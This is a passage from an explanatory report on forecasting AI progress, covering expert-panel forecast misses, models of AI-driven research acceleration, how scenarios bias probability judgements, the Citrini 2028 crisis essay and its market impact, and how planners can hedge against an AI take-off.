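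The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025, it predicted AI's best score on the hard problems of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still wrong by several years, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers deserve less weight than those from the economists' eight-hour survey.

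In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at the 80% success level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If it instead doubles every 4.5 months, the starting rate in AI 2027's timeline model, it will reach eight hours about six months after the Mythos result.

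These misses are a good reason to expect capable AI sooner than the panels did, but they are much weaker evidence about take-off speed, which depends on how much each AI system helps to build the next one. Benchmarks measure only what AI can do on a given date. If the forecasters missed because companies bought more chips than expected, the misses wouldn't show that AI can speed up its own development, and the spending may not keep growing so fast. If AI-assisted research caused the surprise, it would be evidence for a fast take-off, but benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

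A planner also can't just follow the forecasters who did best on the short-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. That may be partly because 38 questions are too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

Hardly any forecasts of AGI itself have resolved yet. The AI Futures Project recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations per second a human brain performs. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 to predict the late 2020s, which could still prove right.

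### The 2050 median for AGI

The panel's 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters.

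The dates are conditional on that agreement. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8, the probability of agreement, gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not therefore puts it several years too early.

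In April 2026, two of AI 2027's authors had median dates for AGI of around 2029 and 2033. These are much earlier than the panel's, even though the authors use a stricter definition, which requires AI to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The difference in definitions therefore can't easily explain the gap. The panel's question also requires a majority to agree that AGI exists, but that agreement is unlikely to take twenty years, so the two groups do disagree about when AGI will arrive.

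Neither set of dates shows how fast AI would improve afterwards. A small pilot survey by METR in August 2025 came closer to estimating this. METR asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

### How many years of progress fit into one

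Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked how far better software alone could advance AI after AI has taken over all AI research, if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Under those conditions, they guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

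The estimate depends on three quantities:

- the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once AI does the research
- the return to research, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles
- the distance to the limits of software, beyond which no algorithm could make better use of the chips.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each of the model's inputs, ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and counted how often each result came up.

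The return to research determines whether progress speeds up or runs down. As software improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, almost the same acceleration as in AI 2027's disputed timeline model. If *r* is 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long.

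The table shows how many years of progress this simple version produces in the first year. The values are illustrative. Software efficiency is assumed to have tripled every year before AI took over, and to have accounted for half of all AI progress.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 8 times | 0.8 years | 4 years | Reaches the limits of software in about 8 months |
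| 32 times | 1.2 years | 16 years | Reaches the limits of software in about 2 months |

The return to research, *r*, affects the result most. When *r* is 0.4, even a 32-fold speed-up yields little more than a year of progress. With an eightfold speed-up, raising *r* from 0.4 to 1.2 increases progress from less than a year's worth to the most the limits allow.

The third quantity then determines the size of the take-off and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain and had others review the guesses. Replying to a reader, one of the two researchers accepted that it was fair to call the range too narrow, and that a wider one would put more probability on very dramatic take-offs. Widening the range would affect the 20% estimate more than the 60% estimate, because three years of progress would use up much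 less of the room for improvement.

There is some data on *r*. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence of how much past research improved algorithms to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered two things that could slow progress, the months needed to train a new AI system and the computing power needed for experiments, and found possible ways around both. However, the data comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly alongside the number of researchers, so it may not show what research can achieve when the supply of chips is fixed.

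### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Davidson and Houlden start from complete automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partial automation could already produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even when nobody adds researchers or chips.

Their condition multiplies three links:

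return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

One estimate measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. The estimate also assumes that 1% more research input raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. A gain of 0.065 points therefore has to add at least 1% to research effort, so a full point has to add at least about 15%.

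Cunningham and colleagues test this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since engineers tend to overstate the gain and their work is only one input to research.

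But the effect is probably getting stronger, so an average over 16 points can understate its current strength. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the choice between them changes the answer:

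| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort that one ECI point must add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3 times (initial training; the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. That is probably wrong, because companies now use far more AI in their research than they did in 2024, and counting that extra effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in an informal note, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

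AI 2027 moved its dates earlier because METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate doesn't settle the question either. A company's progress can double in speed because it has added chips and researchers, or because AI has given it a one-time boost. Neither would keep progress accelerating once the company stopped adding chips and researchers.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be short. If two steps in building an AI system each use half of the computing power, and AI research makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half. Further work on that step then saves almost nothing. Progress might also stay within subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. AI research could then advance quickly while the rest of the economy changes much more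 slowly.

The calibration leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and research and so could strengthen the research loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other, so growth could become explosive even when neither loop would have been enough alone. But politics could slow progress. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and an unconditional forecast has to allow for more such opposition.

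### Are the numbers too fragile to use?

Anyone who thinks such numbers are too fragile to use can point to the previous table, where replacing one input with a different published estimate changes the answer from no to yes. The wording of a question can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented a 23% figure as the chance of rapid AI progress, although, like the economists' 14%, it was a forecast of a panel's later verdict. The institute revised the text after critics pointed this out. Such numbers often reach ministers without their definitions and caveats, and a minister may then treat 23% as if it were as well grounded as an insurer's accident rate. On this view, it is more honest to say that the odds are deeply uncertain than to give a number.

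The usual reply is that planners who leave out the odds still make an implicit assumption about them when they choose a plan. If the agency in the earlier example wants the lowest expected loss and keeps its present staff, it is acting as if very fast progress were less likely than the break-even 12%. If it instead chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, it will pay for the emergency team however unlikely the scenario is, which amounts to acting as if the odds were above 12%.

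The agency can act as if the odds were below 12% without believing it. It may keep its present staff because it has no money, and the 12% itself comes from guesses about losses. Even so, it is useful for officials to write down "we think this is below 12%", because a colleague can then ask why and come back when the evidence changes, which nobody can do if the number is only implied.

The fragility of the odds limits which decisions they can settle. If the agency counts a threefold acceleration by 2029 as very fast progress, the superforecasters' 8% supports keeping the present staff and the experts' 20% supports the emergency team. Existing evidence isn't good enough for the agency to choose between these figures, so it shouldn't claim that the odds determined its decision. A measure with a break-even probability of 1% would be worth its cost on either estimate. Forecasters can therefore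 give a range that settles some decisions but not others, which is more useful than giving no estimate but less decisive than the 14% figure suggests.

### What would narrow the range

METR's note treats the effect of a more capable AI on the pace of algorithmic improvement as the most uncertain link. An AI company could measure this effect by randomly assigning an older model to some of its research teams and a newer one to others, giving them the same computing power, and comparing how much research they finish. A gain of 5% per ECI point would make a self-sustaining loop look unlikely for now, while a gain of 20% would make one hard to dismiss, despite the doubts about the threshold.

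Companies could also publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI researchers. From older estimates, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by AI researchers' share of the budget. For total effort to rise by 15%, their share would have to be at least half, and possibly all, of the budget. By the same calculation, the 9% estimate implies a share of 30% to 60%. The real share is probably lower, which is another reason to doubt the engineers' fourfold figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, outsiders can't tell how close the current share is to the threshold.

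Experiments are the other likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, a software-driven take-off would probably stall early. Figures for the computing power used to train AI systems since 2024 would also help, because without them nobody can say whether algorithms are improving threefold or tenfold a year.

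Even good data may not bring people to agreement if they start very far apart. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave it a 20% chance and the sceptical group 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. If each "yes" answer doubled the odds a sceptic gave to catastrophe, it would take nearly eight independent "yes" answers to move the sceptic from 0.12% to 20%.

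## Whether a label stops readers from taking a scenario as a prediction

Writers of extreme scenarios usually say they are not making a prediction. This tells readers what the writers are claiming, but it may have little effect on what readers believe after picturing the events in detail. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how imagining an event affects people's estimates, using elections, wars and sales figures.

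### Imagining an event makes it seem more likely

In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

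Tversky and Kahneman found smaller differences for an oil question and for a flood question that they gave to students:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

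(The figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.)

The causal link between the two details seems to cause much of the error. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the mistake.

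The Istanbul result may look more reasonable given that nobody saw both versions of the question, so no forecaster contradicted himself. An analyst who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland might reasonably raise her estimate of a suspension on seeing the invasion mentioned. Others may have instead estimated how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start from that conditional estimate, which is much higher, and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that Russia won't invade.

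People make far fewer of these mistakes when the question requires them to count cases, for example how many men out of 100. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins recounts a long dispute over the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that counting cases makes the errors disappear. Collins sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings.

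Whichever explanation is right, a reader of an AI scenario is in the same position as the forecasters who read about Poland. She sees one route to a disaster, with its causes explained, and none of the other routes.

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even when the scenario includes no cause. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined, before the 1976 US presidential election, that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The result of a second experiment, about a university football team's coming season, was less clear because the effect appeared in only one of two versions of the story.

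Other researchers have found the same effect with other events. In 1982, Gregory and two colleagues asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and those people then thought the event more likely to happen to them. But the effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who had to imagine an illness with vague symptoms came to think they were less likely to catch it. An economy run by superhuman AI is also hard to imagine, so reading a take-off scenario could make some people think such an outcome less likely.

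None of these experiments tested a disclaimer. However, Carroll's students knew from the start that they were only imagining a Carter win, since nobody had told them he would win. That knowledge was similar to a "not a prediction" label, and it didn't prevent the effect.

Expertise does not stop readers from taking a scenario as a prediction either. Philip Tetlock, who later helped design the short-range questions for telling scenarios apart, once had political experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Bryan Caplan describes the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes in Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also raised the experts' odds for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less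 accurate. Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were better forecasters in most of his research, but here the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst because they could think of a way for almost anything to happen.

This kind of error could change a plan. Suppose an official at the agency with the emergency team would normally give very fast AI progress an 8% chance. If reading scenarios inflates her estimate by the same proportion as in the Canadian exercise, it will rise to 12.6%, just above the break-even probability of 12%. She would then pay for the team, although nothing about AI had changed.

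An expert who has given odds for every outcome can notice that they add up to 158%, which is too much, and scale them down. Tetlock and his colleagues taught participants in a later forecasting tournament to check for this error. Someone who has read a single scenario and vaguely feels that it might happen can't make the same check, because they have no set of odds to add up.

### Two opposite scenarios may not cancel out

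One remedy is to give readers both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, so that each balances the other. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw graphs of demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks, then forecast demand for the following week. The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

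One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. For one phone, the best case mentioned strong reviews, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

The forecasts of students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average. Those of students who read mildly worded scenarios were off by 24.3 units, and those of students who read strongly worded ones by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program that had only the past demand was off by 10.7.

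Goodwin and colleagues think the students used whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement in the graph and ignored the other. If demand had just gone up at random, the good reviews seemed to explain the rise. In the less noisy graphs, each unit by which last week's demand exceeded the average should have made almost no difference to the students' forecasts, but it raised them by about 1.1 units without scenarios and about 1.5 with them.

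Reading the scenarios also didn't make the students less confident. Their stated confidence implied too narrow a range of demand in 402 of 408 cases, whether or not they had read scenarios. Those who had read them still rated their usefulness above 4 out of 5. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül had already found in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013) that people who received scenarios with a forecast became more confident in the ranges they gave. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol found that scenarios raised confidence in sales forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. Results in other settings, such as strategy and personal decisions, have been mixed.

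The comparison between mild and strong wording is the closest thing here to a test of a label. In the mild scenario, demand "may" be slightly higher, and in the strong one, the writer strongly expects an increase. If readers treat these alike, they might also pay little attention to a sentence that disclaims prediction. But Goodwin and colleagues warn that their change of wording may not have worked as intended. With about 23 students in each group, they could also easily have missed a modest effect.

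Officials who read the UK government's set of five AI scenarios may also remember mainly the one that fits recent news, such as Take-Off after a month of impressive AI releases or Slow Burn after a fall in technology shares. They would still feel that they had considered the whole range.

No randomised experiment seems to have tested any of this with AI scenarios. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues read a detailed description of rapid AI progress and still gave it only a 14% chance, so a description doesn't persuade everyone. But no comparison group gave odds without reading it, so we can't tell whether the description raised or lowered the figure. Evidence on other subjects is thin too. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), which compared scenarios with forecasts as aids for choosing a fisheries policy, reports that little research had measured the effects of either.

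An experiment with AI scenarios would be cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read the same take-off story with no label, with a disclaimer, with a stated probability, or with short descriptions of other routes to the same outcome. A control group would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the outcome and divide a fixed budget among several plans. The budget task matters because a disclaimer could change what people say about a scenario without changing what they do.

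### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

The *conjunction rule* is the part of probability theory that the two Istanbul groups' answers seem to violate. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability of a whole chain of events is the product of the steps' probabilities, where each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given those before it, the probability of the complete story is

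0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A reader can agree with every step of a scenario and still believe a story that has only a one-in-nine chance of happening. Each added detail lowers the story's probability or leaves it the same, even if it makes the story more convincing.

Sceptics often use this calculation to dismiss AI scenarios, but planners rarely need the whole story to come true. Suppose the story ends in mass unemployment and only three of its ten steps are needed for that, while the other seven determine which companies fail first and who wins an election. The three steps have a combined probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. There may be other ways to get there as well. If an outcome has ten independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one of them happens is

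1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Each route would be unlikely on its own. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability from scenarios tend to favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A detailed story about an AI disaster could therefore make readers overestimate the chance of that disaster and underestimate the chance of disaster in general. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate that probability.

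It is also easy to make a scenario look too unlikely by multiplying probabilities as if its events were independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI replaces a large share of office workers and a 20% chance of a mortgage crisis. Multiplying the two gives 6%. But people who lose well-paid jobs are more likely to stop paying their mortgages, so the layoffs might raise the chance of a crisis to 60%. The chance of both happening would then be 18%.

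A critic can also make any outcome look improbable by dividing the route to it into more steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a total probability of about 11%, while twenty give about 1%. But if the twenty steps are just the original ten split in half, the probability of each should rise to about 89%, and the total should stay at 11%. People who forget to raise the probabilities get a lower total only because they counted more steps.

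### The Citrini essay

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by James van Geelen and Alap Shah. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen and Shah wrote that their sole intent was to model a possibility others had neglected, and that they hoped to leave readers better prepared for unlikely bad outcomes.

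The rest of the essay is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In the memo, AI agents have replaced many software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the money they save on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Output keeps growing, but laid-off workers move into worse jobs and buy less, and the AI agents don't buy anything. Van Geelen and Shah call this output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts without reaching ordinary consumers.

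In the story, the damage starts in software. According to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026), coding agents can quickly copy the main features of products from companies such as Asana and Zapier, so customers demand lower prices or don't renew. According to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), software companies owned by private equity then default on billions of dollars of debt, and borrowers who once had safe, well-paid jobs default on their mortgages, in a market worth $13 trillion. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of US shares falls 38%.

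Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that 16 million people read the essay on the social network X, and that the next day IBM's shares fell nearly 13% and shares in KKR, an investment firm, fell 9%. The wider market fell too. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the week's dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

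Investors also had reasons to sell that didn't depend on the fictional memo, especially in IBM's case. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Many banks and governments run such programs on IBM mainframes, so the announcement gave investors a direct reason to sell IBM. President Trump had also announced new global tariffs that weekend, which gave them a reason to sell shares in general.

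The size of the falls points the same way. An investor who thinks a share would lose 38% of its value in the scenario, and who raises the scenario's probability from 1% to 4%, should pay about 1.1% less for the share:

(0.04 − 0.01) × 38% ≈ 1.1%

The whole market could therefore have fallen slightly even if investors still thought the scenario very unlikely. They might also have sold because they expected other people to panic. But even if IBM would become worthless in the scenario, a 13% fall in its share price would require the scenario's probability to rise by 13 percentage points in one day. The COBOL announcement better explains most of IBM's fall.

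The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the Citrini essay with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners although the programme occasionally told them it was a drama. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, which makes the play a weaker precedent. Share prices don't show what individual readers believed about the Citrini essay, so the best evidence that people took it as a prediction is what they wrote.

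The Online Citizen's headline presented the scenario as a warning of an economic collapse in 2028. Lichtenberg, in *Fortune*, calls the essay hypothetical but also writes that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. Other readers took it as a scenario, as the authors had asked. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, called the memo a powerful stress test and suggested that it squeezed 10 to 20 years of possible change into a few. The label evidently worked for some readers, though Li might have read the memo that way without it.

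### What the rebuttal refuted

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, who mocked the idea that anyone could infer future job destruction from an online scenario when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead. This is a fair point against a forecast, but van Geelen and Shah had written that they weren't making one.

Several of Flight's other arguments also concern how likely a crash is by 2028. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. This is evidence against a crash, but it doesn't show how a bank or a pension fund would fare in one, so it gives a risk manager no reason to skip the test.

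Flight's economic arguments are more damaging because they challenge the link between better AI and a crash. He argued that if companies replace workers on a huge scale, they will need far more computing power, which will raise its price. Companies will stop automating a task once automating it costs more than paying a person to do it. Flight also argued that cheaper production lowers prices and raises profits, so consumers can buy more and shareholders spend or reinvest their gains. For demand to collapse as it does in the essay, wages would have to collapse and the owners of capital would have to spend nothing.

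If Flight is right about this, the scenario also fails as a stress test, since a bank shouldn't prepare for losses that can't occur together. But he may have overstated what the scenario requires. Demand can fall for a year or two if shareholders spend their gains more slowly than laid-off workers cut back. Rising computing costs might also protect some jobs but not most.

Lichtenberg mentions a historical case that supports a milder version of the story. In Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Workers can therefore go decades without sharing in the gains from new machines. The British economy kept growing, though, so the case doesn't show that demand will collapse. A planner could reasonably test against stagnant wages with more confidence than against a 38% fall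 in share prices.

### What the traders were betting on

Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, opened a contract on whether "the Citrini scenario" would happen. In an article of its own in March 2026, the company put the odds at about 30% and suggested that the threat was "more plausible than some may think". The price was 31% in mid-June on Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a page that also gives the contract's rules. Traders who bet on "yes" win if at least three of these five things happen before July 2028:

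- unemployment exceeds 10%
- the S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract opened
- house prices fall more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities
- labour's share of national income falls below 50% in any quarter
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier in any month.

None of the conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 would have met three of them, because shares fell by more than half, house prices collapsed in cities such as Phoenix, and annual inflation was negative for much of 2009. The recession in the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test would meet at least two. The price therefore includes the chance of an ordinary severe recession, and Kalshi had no good reason to treat it as the probability of an AI crisis.

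The conjunction rule gives another way to check. If the Citrini crash requires rapid AI progress, it can't be more likely than rapid AI progress. Karger's economists gave such progress a 14% chance by 2030, a later deadline than the contract's. Either the traders expected much faster AI than the economists did, or they thought less capable AI could cause the crash, or they were mostly betting on something else.

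The price may not be a good estimate even of the five conditions. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), a machine-written market report with some inconsistent figures, lists only $876 of trading on one day in June. With so little trading, a wrong price can last a long time. Octagon's own model estimated the contract's probability at 18.9%.

The contract could also mislead people by resolving to "no" when part of the scenario had come true. If AI put millions of people out of work while share prices and house prices rose, the traders who bet on "no" would probably win, and a newspaper could report that the Citrini scenario hadn't happened.

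### Two opposite mistakes

Treating a stress test as likely is the more familiar mistake. Newspapers made a version of it with *AI 2027*, though that story was partly a forecast. Some coverage of the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario made it more clearly, by describing the hypothetical recession as an AI crash despite the Fed's warning. The Fed set the scenario's 58% fall in share prices using a rule that ignores why prices had risen. But enthusiasm for AI may have pushed prices up in 2025, so readers can easily assume that AI causes the fall.

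The climate scenario RCP8.5 shows how long this mistake can last. Climate researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four paths for greenhouse gases. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumes rapid population growth, slow technological progress and no climate policy, and it requires coal use to grow roughly fivefold by the end of the century. Scientists had good reason to use such a severe case, because a strong signal is easier to separate from natural variation in the weather. But many papers and news reports called it "business as usual", which readers took to mean the future we would get if nothing changed.

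Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. In 2021, the UN's climate panel noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low. Renewable energy had become much cheaper, and governments had adopted climate policies. The researchers who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling concluded that emissions on that scale had become implausible and chose a lower path as their highest case.

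RCP8.5 had no label warning readers against taking it as a prediction, and the label "business as usual" made it sound like one. The correction took years to reach people who used the results. A planner who relied on a flood map drawn from RCP8.5 in 2018 might not have known that the map showed a severe case.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a stress test as a failed forecast because its events didn't happen. Some people now cite RCP8.5 as proof that climate scientists made a bad prediction, but it wasn't a forecast of emissions. Studies that used it can still show what would happen to crops or coastlines at a given level of warming, and the planet could reach some of those levels with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

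The same will probably happen to the Citrini essay if unemployment is 5% in June 2028. Such a result would say very little about whether banks should have tested themselves against it. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that ten years pass without it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

so a quiet decade is what we should expect even if the danger is real. A bank that held extra capital throughout those ten years didn't waste it.

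Writers can exploit this by answering every criticism with "it's only a scenario". Nothing that happens can then count against them, while their readers still come away more worried. Van Geelen and Shah wanted to prepare people for a risk, which makes sense only if the risk is worth preparing for, so it was reasonable for critics to ask how likely they thought it was. They could have replied with a rough range and named the events in 2026 or 2027 that would make them raise or lower it. That would have helped readers interpret the next jobs report more than a disclaimer could.

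## How much planning should go to the extreme case

Officials may reorganise everything around a stress test if they treat it as a prediction, or do nothing if they dismiss it. How much they should prepare for the extreme case depends on how bad the consequences of each plan would be if their expectations turned out to be wrong.

Suppose a labour ministry has three plans. Under plan A, it ignores the possibility of take-off and goes on training people for office jobs. Under plan B, it does the same but also builds a payment system that could send money to millions of laid-off workers within weeks. Under plan C, it assumes that take-off is coming, closes most of its training colleges and spends the money on the payment system and on income support. These are the losses in billions of pounds:

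| | Ordinary progress | Take-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A: ignore take-off | 0 | 100 |
| Plan B: hedge | 5 | 30 |
| Plan C: assume take-off | 40 | 20 |

An official who treats the stress test as a prediction looks only at the right-hand column and picks plan C, while one who dismisses it looks only at the left-hand column and picks plan A. Neither picks plan B, because it isn't the best plan in either scenario. If the ministry chooses plan B, someone will be able to point out afterwards that another plan would have done better, whichever scenario occurs.

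If take-off has probability *p*, the expected losses are

A: 100p  B: 5 + 25p  C: 40 − 20p

Plan B beats plan A when *p* is above 5/75, or 6.7%, and beats plan C when *p* is below 35/45, or about 78%. At the economists' 14%, the expected losses are 14 for A, 8.5 for B and 37.2 for C. At those odds, preparing only for take-off (C) is much worse than ignoring it (A). Ignoring it is worse when *p* is above one in three.

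The ministry can therefore choose plan B without settling the argument about timelines. Officials should want the payment system and want the colleges to stay open, whether they give take-off a 10% chance or a 70% chance.

This agreement depends on the hedge being cheap. The payment system costs £5 billion whether or not a take-off happens, and prevents £75 billion of damage if one does. If it cost £15 billion instead, the break-even probability against plan A would rise to 20%, so at a take-off probability of 14% the ministry should do without it.

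The same calculation shows how much to spend on preparation. With a 14% chance of take-off, a pound spent on preparation is worthwhile if it prevents at least £7 of damage in a take-off, because 1/0.14 is about 7. Suppose the ministry could spend another £5 billion to prevent a further £20 billion of damage in a take-off. Each extra pound would prevent only £4 of damage, so the ministry should stop at the basic system unless it thinks take-off is more than 25% likely.

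### Minimax regret

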